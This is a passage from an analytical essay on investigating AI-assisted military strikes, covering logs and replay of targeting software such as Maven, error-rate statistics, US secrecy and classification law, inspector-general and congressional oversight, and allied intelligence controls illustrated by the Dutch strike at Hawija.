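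The time an officer spent viewing a target on screen is the weakest of these records taken alone. Twelve seconds may mean that the officer approved the target without checking it, or that the officer had already spent an hour on the paper folder. Viewing times become informative when compared across many targets. If officers spent the same few seconds on well-documented air bases as on buildings with ten-year-old entries, they were probably not checking the entries.

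Override rates are also hard to interpret. If officers accepted 98 per cent of a system's recommendations, the system may have been very good, or the officers may have stopped thinking about what it recommended. To tell which, a reviewer has to find recommendations that were wrong and count how many of them people caught. The military therefore has to keep the rejected recommendations too, but nobody needs them for operations, and a busy headquarters might want to delete them.

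If a software update corrected a fault a week after a strike, the update is evidence about the fault, and the version number lets the military search for other targets that the faulty version processed. An update can also destroy evidence if it overwrites the old model and nobody keeps a copy.

### Replaying the case

Investigators who have a copy of the old model can run the same case through it again, which was never possible with a human analyst. They load the version used at the time, with the same settings, and give it the same images, database entries and instructions. If the output matches the log, the log and the copy are probably sound.

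Then they change one thing at a time. For the school that a database still listed as a barracks, they could remove the old label and leave the images in place. If the building drops off the list of targets, the recommendation depended on the label. If it stays, something in the images was enough to keep it there. They could also swap in a recent photograph that shows the playground to see whether the software would have raised an alarm with current data. These tests help distinguish cases in which the software made an error, passed one on, or failed to catch one.

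A language model may give a different answer each time because it picks its words partly at random, so investigators would run the case many times. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model identified the building as a barracks in 95 of 100 runs with the old label and in 3 of 100 without it. That would show that the label made the difference, even though no single run proves what happened on the day. Asking the model why it made the recommendation is much less useful, because the answer would be new text written afterwards and need not match whatever produced the original output.

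The inputs are usually harder to preserve than the model. A targeting system draws on live databases that people edit every day, so rerunning it in July with July's data would reveal little about a decision made in February. The military would have to store a snapshot of what the system retrieved for each target, or keep the full edit history of each database. Several models may also have worked in sequence, one labelling images, another summarising reports and a third ranking targets, and investigators can't replay the process if the version used of any of them is missing. If the government removed Claude from Maven after barring Anthropic, and kept no copy of the whole system, investigators may already be unable to rerun it on the first day's targets in Iran.

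Replaying the software can show, for example, that it put a school at number 40 on a list, but not whether the officer would have found the school without the list. To determine that, investigators still depend on interviews and records of what the officer saw and did.

### Counting errors across many strikes

A legislator deciding whether to pay for AI would want to know whether it makes mistakes more or less common. Answering that requires comparing strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't, because investigating a single strike shows only what went wrong in that case.

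Suppose that 2 per cent of AI-assisted strikes hit the wrong target and that 1 per cent of the others do. The software has doubled the error rate, but errors are rare either way, so a small sample could easily miss the difference. Statisticians normally want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the "power") and accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting one that does not exist (the "significance level"). The number of strikes to review in each group is then roughly

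n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,316

The first two numbers are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in the two groups, and the last term is the square of the difference to be detected. With about 2,300 strikes in each group, reviewers would expect about 46 errors with AI and 23 without.

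The number is large, but a campaign the size of the one in Iran could reach it. Reviewers could not make the comparison, though, if nobody recorded which strikes used AI. They would know only that 69 of 4,600 strikes were errors, a rate of 1.5 per cent, which is equally consistent with software that doubles the error rate, halves it or makes no difference.

Poor labels do nearly as much damage. If one strike in five in each group belongs in the other, the apparent rates move to 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, and reviewers need about 6,400 strikes in each group to detect the same effect. "AI-assisted" also needs a fixed meaning, and targets that a model found should not carry the same label as targets that it only summarised.

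Reviewers would also have to examine strikes that nobody complained about, or a random sample of them, because errors in remote places may go unreported. They would need to know what sort of target each strike was aimed at, too. If commanders use the software mostly for hurried strikes in cities, those strikes may go wrong more often for reasons unrelated to the software.

Outsiders can only make cruder comparisons. Shabibi writes that the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven aided "remains classified". If somebody has counted them, Central Command's "no way of knowing" is harder to understand. Shabibi therefore looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose afterwards, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This is a fair reply to claims that Maven has made strikes safer, but weak evidence that Maven caused the rise,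 because the number of strikes, the places attacked or the rules for attacking them may also have changed.

### What the suppliers can see

The company that built a model may have useful records. It should know which versions it delivered and how they performed in its own tests. On an ordinary commercial service, it can usually also see users' requests and the model's answers, because they pass through servers it runs or rents.

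On a classified network, the prompts, images and outputs are government secrets, and the government normally decides who may see them. The supplier may have a few cleared engineers who maintain the system, but their clearance does not necessarily entitle them to read a target folder, and they could not share what they read with colleagues who lack clearances. A company may therefore be unable to say whether its model had any part in a particular strike, and its silence, or even a sincere denial, would be poor evidence of whether the model was involved.

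This also weakens the limits a company places on military use. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, The Independent reported. A company can enforce a contract clause setting such limits only if it can find out what the customer did.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its secret and more restricted networks. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. Neither the Pentagon nor the companies have published the contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote on 6 July that the department had disclosed little about the agreements except that they allow all "lawful operational use".

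Senator Elizabeth Warren sent letters to Hegseth and to the heads of seven of the companies, all except OpenAI. Her office's press release, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026), urged them to make the full text of the contracts public. She also asked what safeguards prevent civilian harm and, according to the copy of the release on Capitol Releases, which products the military uses in classified systems and in what situations. Unclassified replies were due by 20 July.

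The full contracts should show an investigator who keeps the logs, for how long, and whether the supplier must preserve old versions of a model. A list of products would narrow down which ones could have played a part in a strike. To establish which of them did, an investigator would need the log for the individual target.

### Who has to keep a log?

The American rules depend on who runs the software, and the name Maven covers two systems. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs the tools that analyse images and video. The Pentagon's chief data and AI office runs the Maven Smart System, the platform commanders work on, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*.

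Intelligence agencies have stricter written rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires them to keep data traceable from a model's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". They must enter each model in a central registry, make their AI auditable, and audit it periodically. They must also tell recipients of data, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced it.

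These rules cover several of the records in the table, but with large exceptions. An agency can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect its sources and methods, and targeting intelligence will often qualify. Each agency audits itself, and the directive guarantees only that the agency's own staff can check the results. The directive also does not specifically require a record of what a military commander saw or how long the commander looked at it.

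The geospatial agency labels some of its work. In 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a template bearing the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), which goes on products that no person has touched. Software fills it in automatically to show whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or both. Whitworth said the agency uses the template because commanders should know what they are looking at, so that they can ask more questions. The agency would not let Breaking Defense publish the template.

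The practice of labelling reports that used AI is sensible, and it shows that recording the use of AI item by item is feasible. But an analyst who types a report's coordinates into a target folder may not copy the label. Unless the folder has a field for it, the commander cannot see where the coordinates came from, and a later investigator finds no indication that AI was used.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded a 2024 presidential memorandum on AI and national security, together with its "associated guidance". The directive was written to carry out the 2024 memorandum, so its standing became less certain. But it also cites acts of Congress as its authority, so it did not necessarily lapse with the memorandum. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a statute separately requires the director of national intelligence to set policies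 on audit documentation and on tracking the systems affected when a model changes. The directive and the statute both apply to intelligence agencies, and it is doubtful how far they cover a platform run by the Pentagon's data office.

The public part of the new memorandum does not require military commands to log what AI recommended or to label its output. It does require AI to be "controllable", which it defines as including the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes, and it holds commanders accountable for legal use. It also directs agencies to prevent suppliers from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is meant to stop companies from interfering with military operations, but following it should also leave a record of approved changes, which a reviewer could use to work out which version was running on a given day.

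The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which covers technical malfunctions and the analysis of what went wrong, but the public text never uses the term again. This suggests that the drafters had mishaps in mind at some stage. The memorandum ordered officials to issue both a governance policy with reporting requirements and a classified annex within 90 days. If the duty to keep logs is in the annex, the public cannot know what the military must record, or whether the missing record in a case like al-Rawi's would now break a rule. Some members of Congress would rather require logs by law.

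## Which secrecy rules stop an investigator, and what do they protect?

Even a complete log is useless to an investigator who isn't allowed to read it. Suppose an investigator wants three records about the Minab school: its description in the target database, the history of edits to that description, and Maven's log for the target. All three are almost certainly secret. But a journalist, a judge, a senator and an inspector general would each face different rules, and some of those rules allow more disclosure than the long silence over Minab suggests.

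### Classification, and the ban on hiding mistakes

The main rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives oversees. Officials may classify information only if the government controls it, it fits one of eight categories, and they can describe the damage they reasonably expect its release to cause. The categories include military operations, intelligence sources and methods, and the weaknesses of systems, so almost any record of a strike fits at least one. If officials have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they are supposed to leave the information unclassified.

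The president, the vice-president, agency heads and officials to whom they have delegated the power in writing make the original decision to classify information. Most people who mark documents only copy the markings on their sources or follow a classification guide. According to the inspector general's report on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal (Department of Defense, 2025), Central Command's guide assigns the secret level to operations emails, briefings on current operations and "operational capabilities or shortfalls". Under such a guide, an analyst's email warning that a target might be a school would be secret before anyone had considered whether its release would do harm. A reviewer's summary of secret files normally starts out secret too.

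The order also bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. This ban might seem to settle cases like Minab. The White House's 1982 order on classification had nearly the same wording.

The ban is weak because the words "in order to" make it depend on motive. Suppose an officer classifies the Minab report because it reveals how seldom American satellites photograph southern Iran, but is also relieved that nobody will read about the Defense Intelligence Agency's mistake. The officer can truthfully cite the satellite coverage as the reason. The ban covers secrecy that serves only to hide an error, and a strike report usually contains something that an official can sincerely want to protect. Officials who break the rule risk only a reprimand or the loss of their job, and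 a breach is not in itself a criminal offence, according to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online.

Anyone authorised to hold classified information can challenge its marking, and the agency must offer an impartial review and protect the objector from retribution. The objector can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the national security adviser's staff. The intelligence agencies could veto the panel's decisions until Obama's 2009 order abolished the veto, as FAS noted at the time. An agency head who loses can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret during that appeal.

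Outsiders have a different procedure, mandatory declassification review. They must describe a document well enough for the agency to find it, and can appeal a refusal to the same panel. The procedure does not cover information involved in a pending lawsuit or certain exempt operational files. Intelligence agencies can also reject requests from organisations, and from individuals who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency both count as intelligence agencies, so either could refuse to consider a request from a bereaved parent in Minab.

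The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which Congress passed to reduce unnecessary secrecy. Sixteen years later, Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, still called overclassification one of the worst and least addressed failures of modern government and blamed administrations of both parties.

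### What Hegseth could release tomorrow

On 15 March 2025, American forces attacked the Houthi movement in Yemen. Two to four hours beforehand, Hegseth sent launch and strike times to a Signal group that included a journalist whom the national security adviser had added. The details matched those in an email that Central Command had marked secret. Hegseth later wrote to the inspector general that the details were general and that he had decided, "in my sole discretion", that they were unclassified or safe to declassify.

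The inspector general accepted that Hegseth, as secretary, had the power to set the classification of any Department of Defense information he communicated. The secretary's decision overrides those of every other classifying official in the department, and only the president can overrule him. But the inspector general also found that Hegseth had broken a separate rule against sending non-public information from a personal phone over an unapproved app, and that this had put the mission and its personnel at risk.

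This finding matters for Minab because the Defense Intelligence Agency belongs to the department, so its description of the school falls under the same power, apart from any details that came from an ally. If Hegseth may lawfully release the time of an attack before it happens, he may release a sentence about a building that American missiles hit months ago. Central Command officials told the inspector general that they sometimes declassify photographs and other details once an operation is over. The classification order also allows an agency head to release information that still qualifies for secrecy if the public interest outweighs the harm, though it gives nobody a right to demand this.

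Keeping the description secret is a choice made by the head of the department under investigation. That doesn't mean releasing the whole file would be wise.

The Signal report also highlights the rule that each paragraph of a classified document should carry its own marking, so that readers know which parts are secret. Central Command's email had markings only at the top and bottom of the page, so readers had to treat every line as secret. When a document contains only a few secrets, the order directs officials to put them in a separate annex whenever practicable. If the Minab report follows these rules, much of the work of preparing the public version that senators requested in July should already be done.

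### Restricted files and closed compartments

Controlled unclassified markings are easier to apply. People permitted to handle such material can mark any item that they decide fits a category, such as defence, privacy or a company's proprietary information. They don't have to describe any damage to national security. The marking can keep a document off public websites, but it isn't a legal ground for refusing a freedom-of-information request, so the agency still has to find an exemption that fits.

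Special access programmes, which restrict secret information to named people, are much harder to get into. Only a few officials can create one, including the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and their principal deputies. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary secrecy rules won't protect it. The head of the Information Security Oversight Office has a right of access, but an agency can limit it to the head and one colleague, or to the head alone.

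Congress gets reports on these programmes, but the defence secretary can leave out the usual details of an especially sensitive one and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. Most of the senators who have written to Hegseth about Minab could not then ask about the programme by name.

Even for ordinary secrets, an investigator needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know". In practice, the office that holds the file often judges that need. Central Command may have kept its Minab interviews from other commanders this way. It could not simply have cited the ordinary limits on passing secrets between agencies, because the order mostly treats the Department of Defense as a single agency for sharing purposes.

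A Pentagon directive from April 2017 gives the department's senior intelligence oversight official "complete and unrestricted access" to intelligence information, including special access programmes, as FAS's *DoD* (2017) reported. That official works for the Pentagon and reviews intelligence activities, not bombing in general, and FAS could not tell from outside how well the arrangement worked. Still, the directive weakens the argument that these programmes cannot safely admit a reviewer.

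### Freedom of information and suppliers' secrets

Almost anyone, including a foreigner, can request an American agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency then decides whether one of nine exemptions applies. The obvious one for a strike file is the first, which covers records that an executive order allows officials to keep secret and that are "in fact properly classified" (text reproduced in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*).

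Those last words give the ban on hiding mistakes most of its legal force. A requester can sue, and the judge must decide the question afresh and may read the documents in private. But judges give great weight to officials' sworn statements about the harm that release would cause, and often rule without reading the documents. The agency can also classify a document after receiving the request if its head, deputy head or senior secrecy official directs the decision. If the existence of a record is itself secret, the agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it has one. Newspapers have obtained strike files under the act, but sometimes only by suing.

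Other exemptions do not require a national security claim. One protects internal advice and drafts, which gives a department a practical reason to keep calling an investigation "ongoing". While the Minab report remains a draft, lawyers can argue that its conclusions belong to an unfinished deliberation, although the act generally requires the department to release purely factual passages that it can separate from the rest. Further exemptions cover personal privacy, law-enforcement records and information protected by another statute.

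Another exemption protects suppliers' trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The agency invokes it, usually after asking the company. If the agency decides to release the information over the company's objection, the company can sue to stop it. Officials who disclose trade secrets without legal authority risk prosecution, so cautious officials will tend to side with the supplier.

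A model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) have obvious commercial value, as do its training data and perhaps its detailed test results. But a line in a targeting log recording that the software displayed the word "barracks" next to a building is the government's own information about a government decision, not the supplier's trade secret. A supplier might object that the log's layout reveals how the product works, but the department could copy out the line without the layout. Courts in commercial disputes routinely let experts read a company's source code under orders that forbid them to pass it on, and a reviewer could work under similar terms.

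### The crash report in *United States v. Reynolds*

On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew's statements. The Secretary of the Air Force refused and formally claimed privilege.

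The trial judge ordered the government to let him read the report privately to decide whether it contained secrets. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as established and ruled for the widows. An appeals court agreed. The award was worth about $500,000 per widow in 2008 prices, according to the ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision by six votes to three and established the modern state secrets privilege. The privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would expose military secrets. Only the government can claim it, and the head of the department concerned must do so formally after personally considering the matter. The judge must then decide whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger to national security.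 The more a plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege applies no matter how much the plaintiff needs the evidence. If the judge can see the danger from the circumstances, the judge should not insist on reading the document.

The Court thought the danger was plain, because the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. It also thought the widows' need for the report was modest, since the government had offered to let them question the surviving crew. It therefore upheld the privilege without reading the report. The widows later settled for about three-quarters of the original award.

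About half a century after the crash, the daughter of one of the dead men obtained the declassified report. It attributed the crash to errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, and showed that the secret project had nothing to do with it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *court will not revisit state secrets ruling based false record*. The families told the Supreme Court that the Air Force had lied in its sworn statements, but the Court declined to reopen the case.

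The government denied the accusation of fraud in a federal court in Philadelphia in January 2004 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004), and an appeals court sided with it in 2005. The judges reasoned that the Air Force could have been truthfully claiming that the report would reveal details of the bomber and its mission, even if it contained nothing about the secret equipment. A detail of a B-29 that looks harmless now may have been useful to Soviet engineers in 1950.

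The appeals court may well be right that nobody lied, but the 1953 procedure was still flawed. By the government's own account, the secrets were some details about an aircraft, while the widows needed the passages about mechanics and crew. A judge who had read the report could have separated them. Because no judge read it, the privilege covered the whole document, and nobody outside the government could tell that the reason for secrecy applied to only part of it.

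*Reynolds* has limited direct relevance to a strike abroad, because the statute under which the widows sued excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims over combat in wartime. Families from Minab or al-Qaim would therefore probably lose before the government invoked the privilege. In 1992 a federal appeals court used the combat exclusion to dismiss claims over Iran Air Flight 655, including those against companies that had built the Aegis system.

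The privilege is more likely to matter when someone whom those exclusions do not stop, such as an American soldier's family, sues a supplier. An Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in 1987, and a dead sailor's family sued the makers of the ship's defensive weapons. The government invoked the privilege, and in 1991 an appeals court upheld the dismissal because the family could not prove a defect without secret design data and rules of engagement. A lawsuit over faulty targeting software would face the same difficulty.

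### How the secretary can stop the inspector general

An inspector general seems to avoid most of these problems, since the office belongs to the department and its staff hold clearances. In general, an agency head may not prevent an inspector general from carrying out an inquiry. Congress made an exception for defence in section 408 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5*. It places the Pentagon's inspector general under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" in any inquiry that needs information about:

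- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- criminal investigations related to national security that other parts of the department are conducting
- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The secretary of defense can forbid the inspector general to start or finish an inquiry that needs intelligence or operational plans, to see that information, or to issue a subpoena, if he decides that national security requires it. Any serious inquiry into a mistaken strike would probably need such information. The inspector general must report any use of this power to Congress within 30 days, and the secretary then has another 30 days to send his reasons. The statute provides no appeal. The main deterrents are publicity and pressure from Congress, which probably have some effect, since a secretary who stopped an inquiry into a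 strike that killed schoolchildren would have to explain the decision to several committees.

A secretary can also obstruct an inquiry without using the power. In the Signal case, Hegseth declined an interview and would not hand over his phone. The inspector general cannot subpoena federal employees to testify. Signal had automatically deleted many of the messages, and the department refused to provide a fuller transcript from the White House, saying it had not created it. The inspector general eventually relied on the version The Atlantic had published.

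The inspector general can subpoena people outside the government, such as a retired analyst or a supplier's engineer, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice, and can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Unless the secretary intervenes, such subpoenas may be one of the better ways to find out what the companies behind Maven know.

### What Congress can demand

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, because their office entitles them to receive secrets, but their staff do. Members still depend on the executive branch to hand over the file on a strike. A committee can ask for it, threaten to cut a budget, or issue a subpoena. If officials refuse the subpoena, the president may claim executive privilege, a right to keep some communications within the executive branch confidential. Congress can hold a witness in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether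 to prosecute, and a civil suit can outlast the two-year term of the Congress that brought it.

On 20 November 2026, President Trump made it harder for congressional committees to bypass the Pentagon and question its suppliers. A new executive order requires all federal contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that the White House or an agency considers privileged. Higham (2026), in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*, reported that companies that disobey could lose their contracts and be barred from new ones, though the penalties are not automatic. The order came weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress.

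A committee's questions about Maven's logs, versions or test results would concern a contractor's work for the executive branch, so the supplier would have to report them and might be told to withhold its correspondence with the Pentagon. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority*, argues that companies must now choose between an immediate threat to their business and contempt proceedings later. A firm that sells mainly to the government would probably fear losing its contracts more. It isn't settled whether the executive order would protect a company that defied a valid subpoena.

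### What secrecy protects, and from whom

Secrecy is sometimes used to avoid blame, but there are also good reasons to keep parts of a strike file secret. How strong those reasons are depends on who is asking to see the file. The enemy can read anything released to the public. A judge can read the file in private, although a civil plaintiff usually cannot see it. A cleared reviewer can read it in a secure room and publish only what the rules allow.

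| Reason for secrecy | Against the public | Against a court | Against a cleared reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and methods | Strong, but mostly for how the military knew something | Moderate; a judge can read privately | Weak, except for informants' names |
| A model's blind spots | Strong while the model is in use | Moderate; technical experts need clearances | Very weak |
| Harmless facts that reveal much together | Strong for bulk data, weak for one strike | Weak for one strike | Weak |
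| Candour of witnesses | Moderate for interviews, weak for logs | Moderate if testimony could harm the witness | Weak if the reviewer cannot punish |
| Fair trials | Strong for a limited time | Weak; the court needs the evidence | Weak if prosecutors agree the timing |
| Trade secrets | Moderate for a model's design, weak for logs | Weak | Weak, unless the reviewer works for a rival |

Rules that protect **sources and methods** can keep a target file secret because its details could identify an informant. If the Pentagon publishes a file that mentions a meeting only four people attended, the other side has four suspects, and one of them may die. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* that, when President Trump said in July 2026 that one of his officials could declassify "whatever" he wanted, a former official warned that careless releases could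 expose hacking tools, damage foreign relationships and get people killed. Publishing satellite images carries a similar risk because their sharpness reveals how much detail the satellite can capture.

These dangers come mostly from revealing how the military learned something, so it is often safer to publish what it believed. For example, a report could say that the database described the building as a barracks and that nobody had updated the entry since 2013 (the year is invented) without revealing an informant or a satellite. A reviewer needs more than that, including the images, but can usually work with a code in place of an informant's name.

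AI adds a new reason for secrecy, because a model's flaws appear wherever the military runs it. An enemy who reads that a model tends to mistake fuel lorries for missile carriers can park missile carriers among fuel lorries on every front. The same tendency in one human analyst would be of little use to the enemy. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI told agencies to guard advanced models from foreign adversaries. But if a public strike report revealed a model's weaknesses, an enemy could exploit them without stealing the model.

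This is a strong reason to withhold a model's failures by terrain, its confidence thresholds and the images that caused its errors. The reason holds until the developer has fixed the flaw or the military has retired every model that has it. *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 essay in Just Security, proposed that agencies publish annual reports with error rates and thresholds. A single overall error rate would probably be safe to publish. Thresholds for a targeting system look riskier than the essay allows, though its proposals were mainly about domestic surveillance and vetting.

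A reviewer investigating whether a model's blind spot caused a death needs to know the model's blind spots, even though they must be kept from the enemy. And if the software only passed on an outdated label, as the public evidence suggests for Minab, explaining the mistake may not reveal any weakness in the model.

**Harmless facts in combination.** The classification order allows officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. For example, the dates of all the photographs in a thousand target files might show how often satellites pass over each province, and therefore when to move a missile launcher unseen, even though the date of one photograph is of little use to anyone.

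Outsiders find this argument very hard to rebut because the government can concede that each item is harmless on its own and still refuse to release it. But while the argument supports withholding the thousand dates, it does little to justify withholding just one. Even if the error rates for AI-assisted and other strikes were safe to publish, the argument could also justify keeping the detailed data behind them secret. A reviewer would have to see the combined data, since a pattern of errors may be visible only there.

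Some secrecy rules protect **candour**, since people may admit a mistake more readily if they know that the admission will stay private. The Air Force's claim in *Reynolds* rested partly on regulations that protected accident investigations. That protection makes sense, because a mechanic who expects the widows' lawyers to read every word will be careful about what he says. The same applies to an analyst who dismissed an alert about Minab.

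An investigator could keep the interviews private and publish the findings, or promise not to pass statements to disciplinary boards. The military can also publish some of what witnesses say. Its public account of the Vincennes shooting down Flight 655 quoted officers about their own errors, though nobody can know what they would have added in confidence. The argument for keeping interviews confidential does not extend to Maven's log, because software records the same thing whether or not anybody will publish it.

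Secrecy can protect a **fair trial** when prosecutors might charge someone. Early publication could affect witnesses' memories or influence the panel that hears the case, and a senior official's comments could prejudice a court martial. This is a good reason to delay publication until the trial ends or prosecutors decide not to bring charges, but it cannot justify hiding evidence from the court. In federal criminal trials, a 1980 statute lets judges approve unclassified summaries in place of secret documents, and if no adequate substitute exists, the prosecution may have to drop charges. A civil plaintiff has no such protection under *Reynolds* and loses the evidence.

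The government has also published accounts of secret activities that went wrong. Just Security's essay cites the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Officials must review the court's significant opinions and release as much as practicable. The published versions describe breaches of the law and of the court's orders, with some operational details blacked out. The Signal report is a closer example because it deals with air strikes. The original was secret, but the department published a redacted version less than nine months after the strikes. An equivalent document on Minab would leave out images and sources but still show who last checked the entry.

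The remaining objection to admitting even a cleared reviewer is that every additional reader might leak. Suppose, with invented figures, that each reader independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year. If 200 people can see a file, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18.1 per cent, and adding five reviewers raises it to 18.5 per cent. If only ten people can see it, adding five reviewers raises the chance from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent, a much larger proportional increase. The objection is therefore reasonable for a tiny compartment but weak for a target file that has already passed through several headquarters.

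The classification order already lets agencies waive the need-to-know requirement for historians and some former senior officials, if the agency finds in writing that access is consistent with national security. Someone investigating a recent air strike has at least as good a reason to read the file as a historian studying an old one. But access is also easy to revoke. A provision of the U.S. Code (2014) lets an agency head end someone's access without the usual explanation and chance to respond if he or she decides that those procedures would endanger national security. A reviewer whose clearance depends on the Pentagon could therefore lose it while investigating the Pentagon.

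## How do alliances keep strike evidence from investigators?

Even an American reviewer with every clearance may find that the United States cannot release part of a strike file without an ally's permission. Allies share intelligence on condition of originator control, which means the recipient may pass it on only with the consent of the state or agency that produced it. The American classification order supports this rule by presuming that unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's information damages national security.

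### How originator control works

Suppose state A photographs a workshop and sends a report on it to a coalition headquarters in state C. Staff there turn the report into a target folder, and aircraft from state B bomb the workshop. The blast kills families living next door, and B's parliament appoints an investigator.

The investigator starts with B's own records, such as the pilots' orders and the cockpit video. B can release these without asking A if nothing in them comes from A. But the orders probably repeat A's description of the workshop, so B has to black it out or ask A for permission. B's officers may have had a copy of A's report for years with no right to show it to the investigator. If A refuses permission, B's courts have no practical way to compel it. If A's report drew on an informant run by state D, A has to ask D before it can agree.

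C's veto is narrower, because hosting a headquarters doesn't give a state control over information that others produced there. C controls what its own officers contributed, and the base agreement may let it turn visitors away. Some hosts do not want the base mentioned at all. For years, American press releases gave the location of units at Al Udeid, the air base in Qatar, only as "an undisclosed location in Southwest Asia".

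A, B and C can all be acting in good faith. A is protecting a camera, B is keeping a promise and C is avoiding trouble with its neighbours, but the investigator still cannot find out why anyone thought the workshop was a target.

### Deaths without a country

The American-led coalition against Islamic State published regular reports on civilian deaths that gave dates and places but usually not the country whose aircraft had dropped the bomb. By June 2023 it had admitted 1,437 casualties, while Airwars (2023) had tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from its actions.

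The coalition left each government to speak for its own aircraft, and most said little. They usually cited crew safety, which was a serious concern after Islamic State burned a captured Jordanian pilot to death. A government with only a few jets in the campaign also had political reasons to avoid being linked to a particular bombed street.

Some partners' silence then led the United States to withhold information too. While it identified its own mistaken strikes, any it did not claim had to belong to one of about a dozen partners. It agreed to stop so that nobody could find those partners' strikes by elimination. In 2017 Airwars and Foreign Policy reported that these partners had killed at least 80 civilians, by the coalition's own count, and that none had accepted responsibility. A family could therefore have the coalition's official admission that it had killed their relatives and still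 not know which government to ask for an explanation.

The coalition can name the country that carried out a strike when doing so exposes no partner. In a report covering late 2024, the coalition's military command, Operation Inherent Resolve, found that two civilians had probably died in "a U.S. strike" near al-Qaim and al-Mayadeen on 2 February 2024. The United States had already announced that it carried out that night's attacks.

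### The bombing of Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a building in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where Islamic State made armoured vehicles for suicide attacks. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed or damaged many surrounding buildings. The press estimated at the time that 70 to 150 people had died, including fighters. The Dutch government now says that at least 70 civilians died. In a 2026 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the MP Kati Piri gave a figure of 85.

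The Dutch public did not learn for more than four years that its air force was responsible for the Hawija strike. In 2018 the defence ministry told parliament that prosecutors had confirmed civilian casualties in three Dutch strikes, but gave no places, dates or numbers. The broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed the Dutch role in October 2019, and the defence minister had to admit that her predecessor had misinformed parliament shortly after the attack. Parliament voted unanimously for an independent inquiry, and the government appointed a commission led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager. The commission published its report in January 2025 (Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025)).

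The Dutch planners knew that the building in Hawija was a bomb factory, but they had no intelligence of their own about it and could not check what the Americans told them. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) summarises the commission's finding that the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) chose and developed the targets, then passed them to other countries to bomb. A Dutch officer, the "red card holder", could refuse a mission that broke the law of war or Dutch instructions, but had no Dutch military lawyer present to advise and could judge a target only by the information the coalition had chosen to share.

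The estimate of civilian harm at Hawija also left out any further explosions the strike might set off. The Intercept (2022) quotes an email in the American files insisting that the estimate was "perfectly accurate", because the method "does not account for secondary explosions". Staff could therefore follow the method correctly and still get a low figure for a building full of explosives near people's homes. The commission concluded that the Dutch had too little intelligence and that those involved had knowingly taken risks.

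The US military carried out two inquiries into the strike. The first was a short assessment of whether civilians had died, and the Dutch ministry had an unredacted copy from June 2015. The second was a full command investigation. Although the Netherlands had dropped the bombs, the United States sent the ministry only a partly blacked-out summary of this investigation in January 2016. Media organisations later got more of it from the Pentagon through the American Freedom of Information Act. The ministry received a longer summary and 24 annexes, also partly blacked out, only after that, in 2020.

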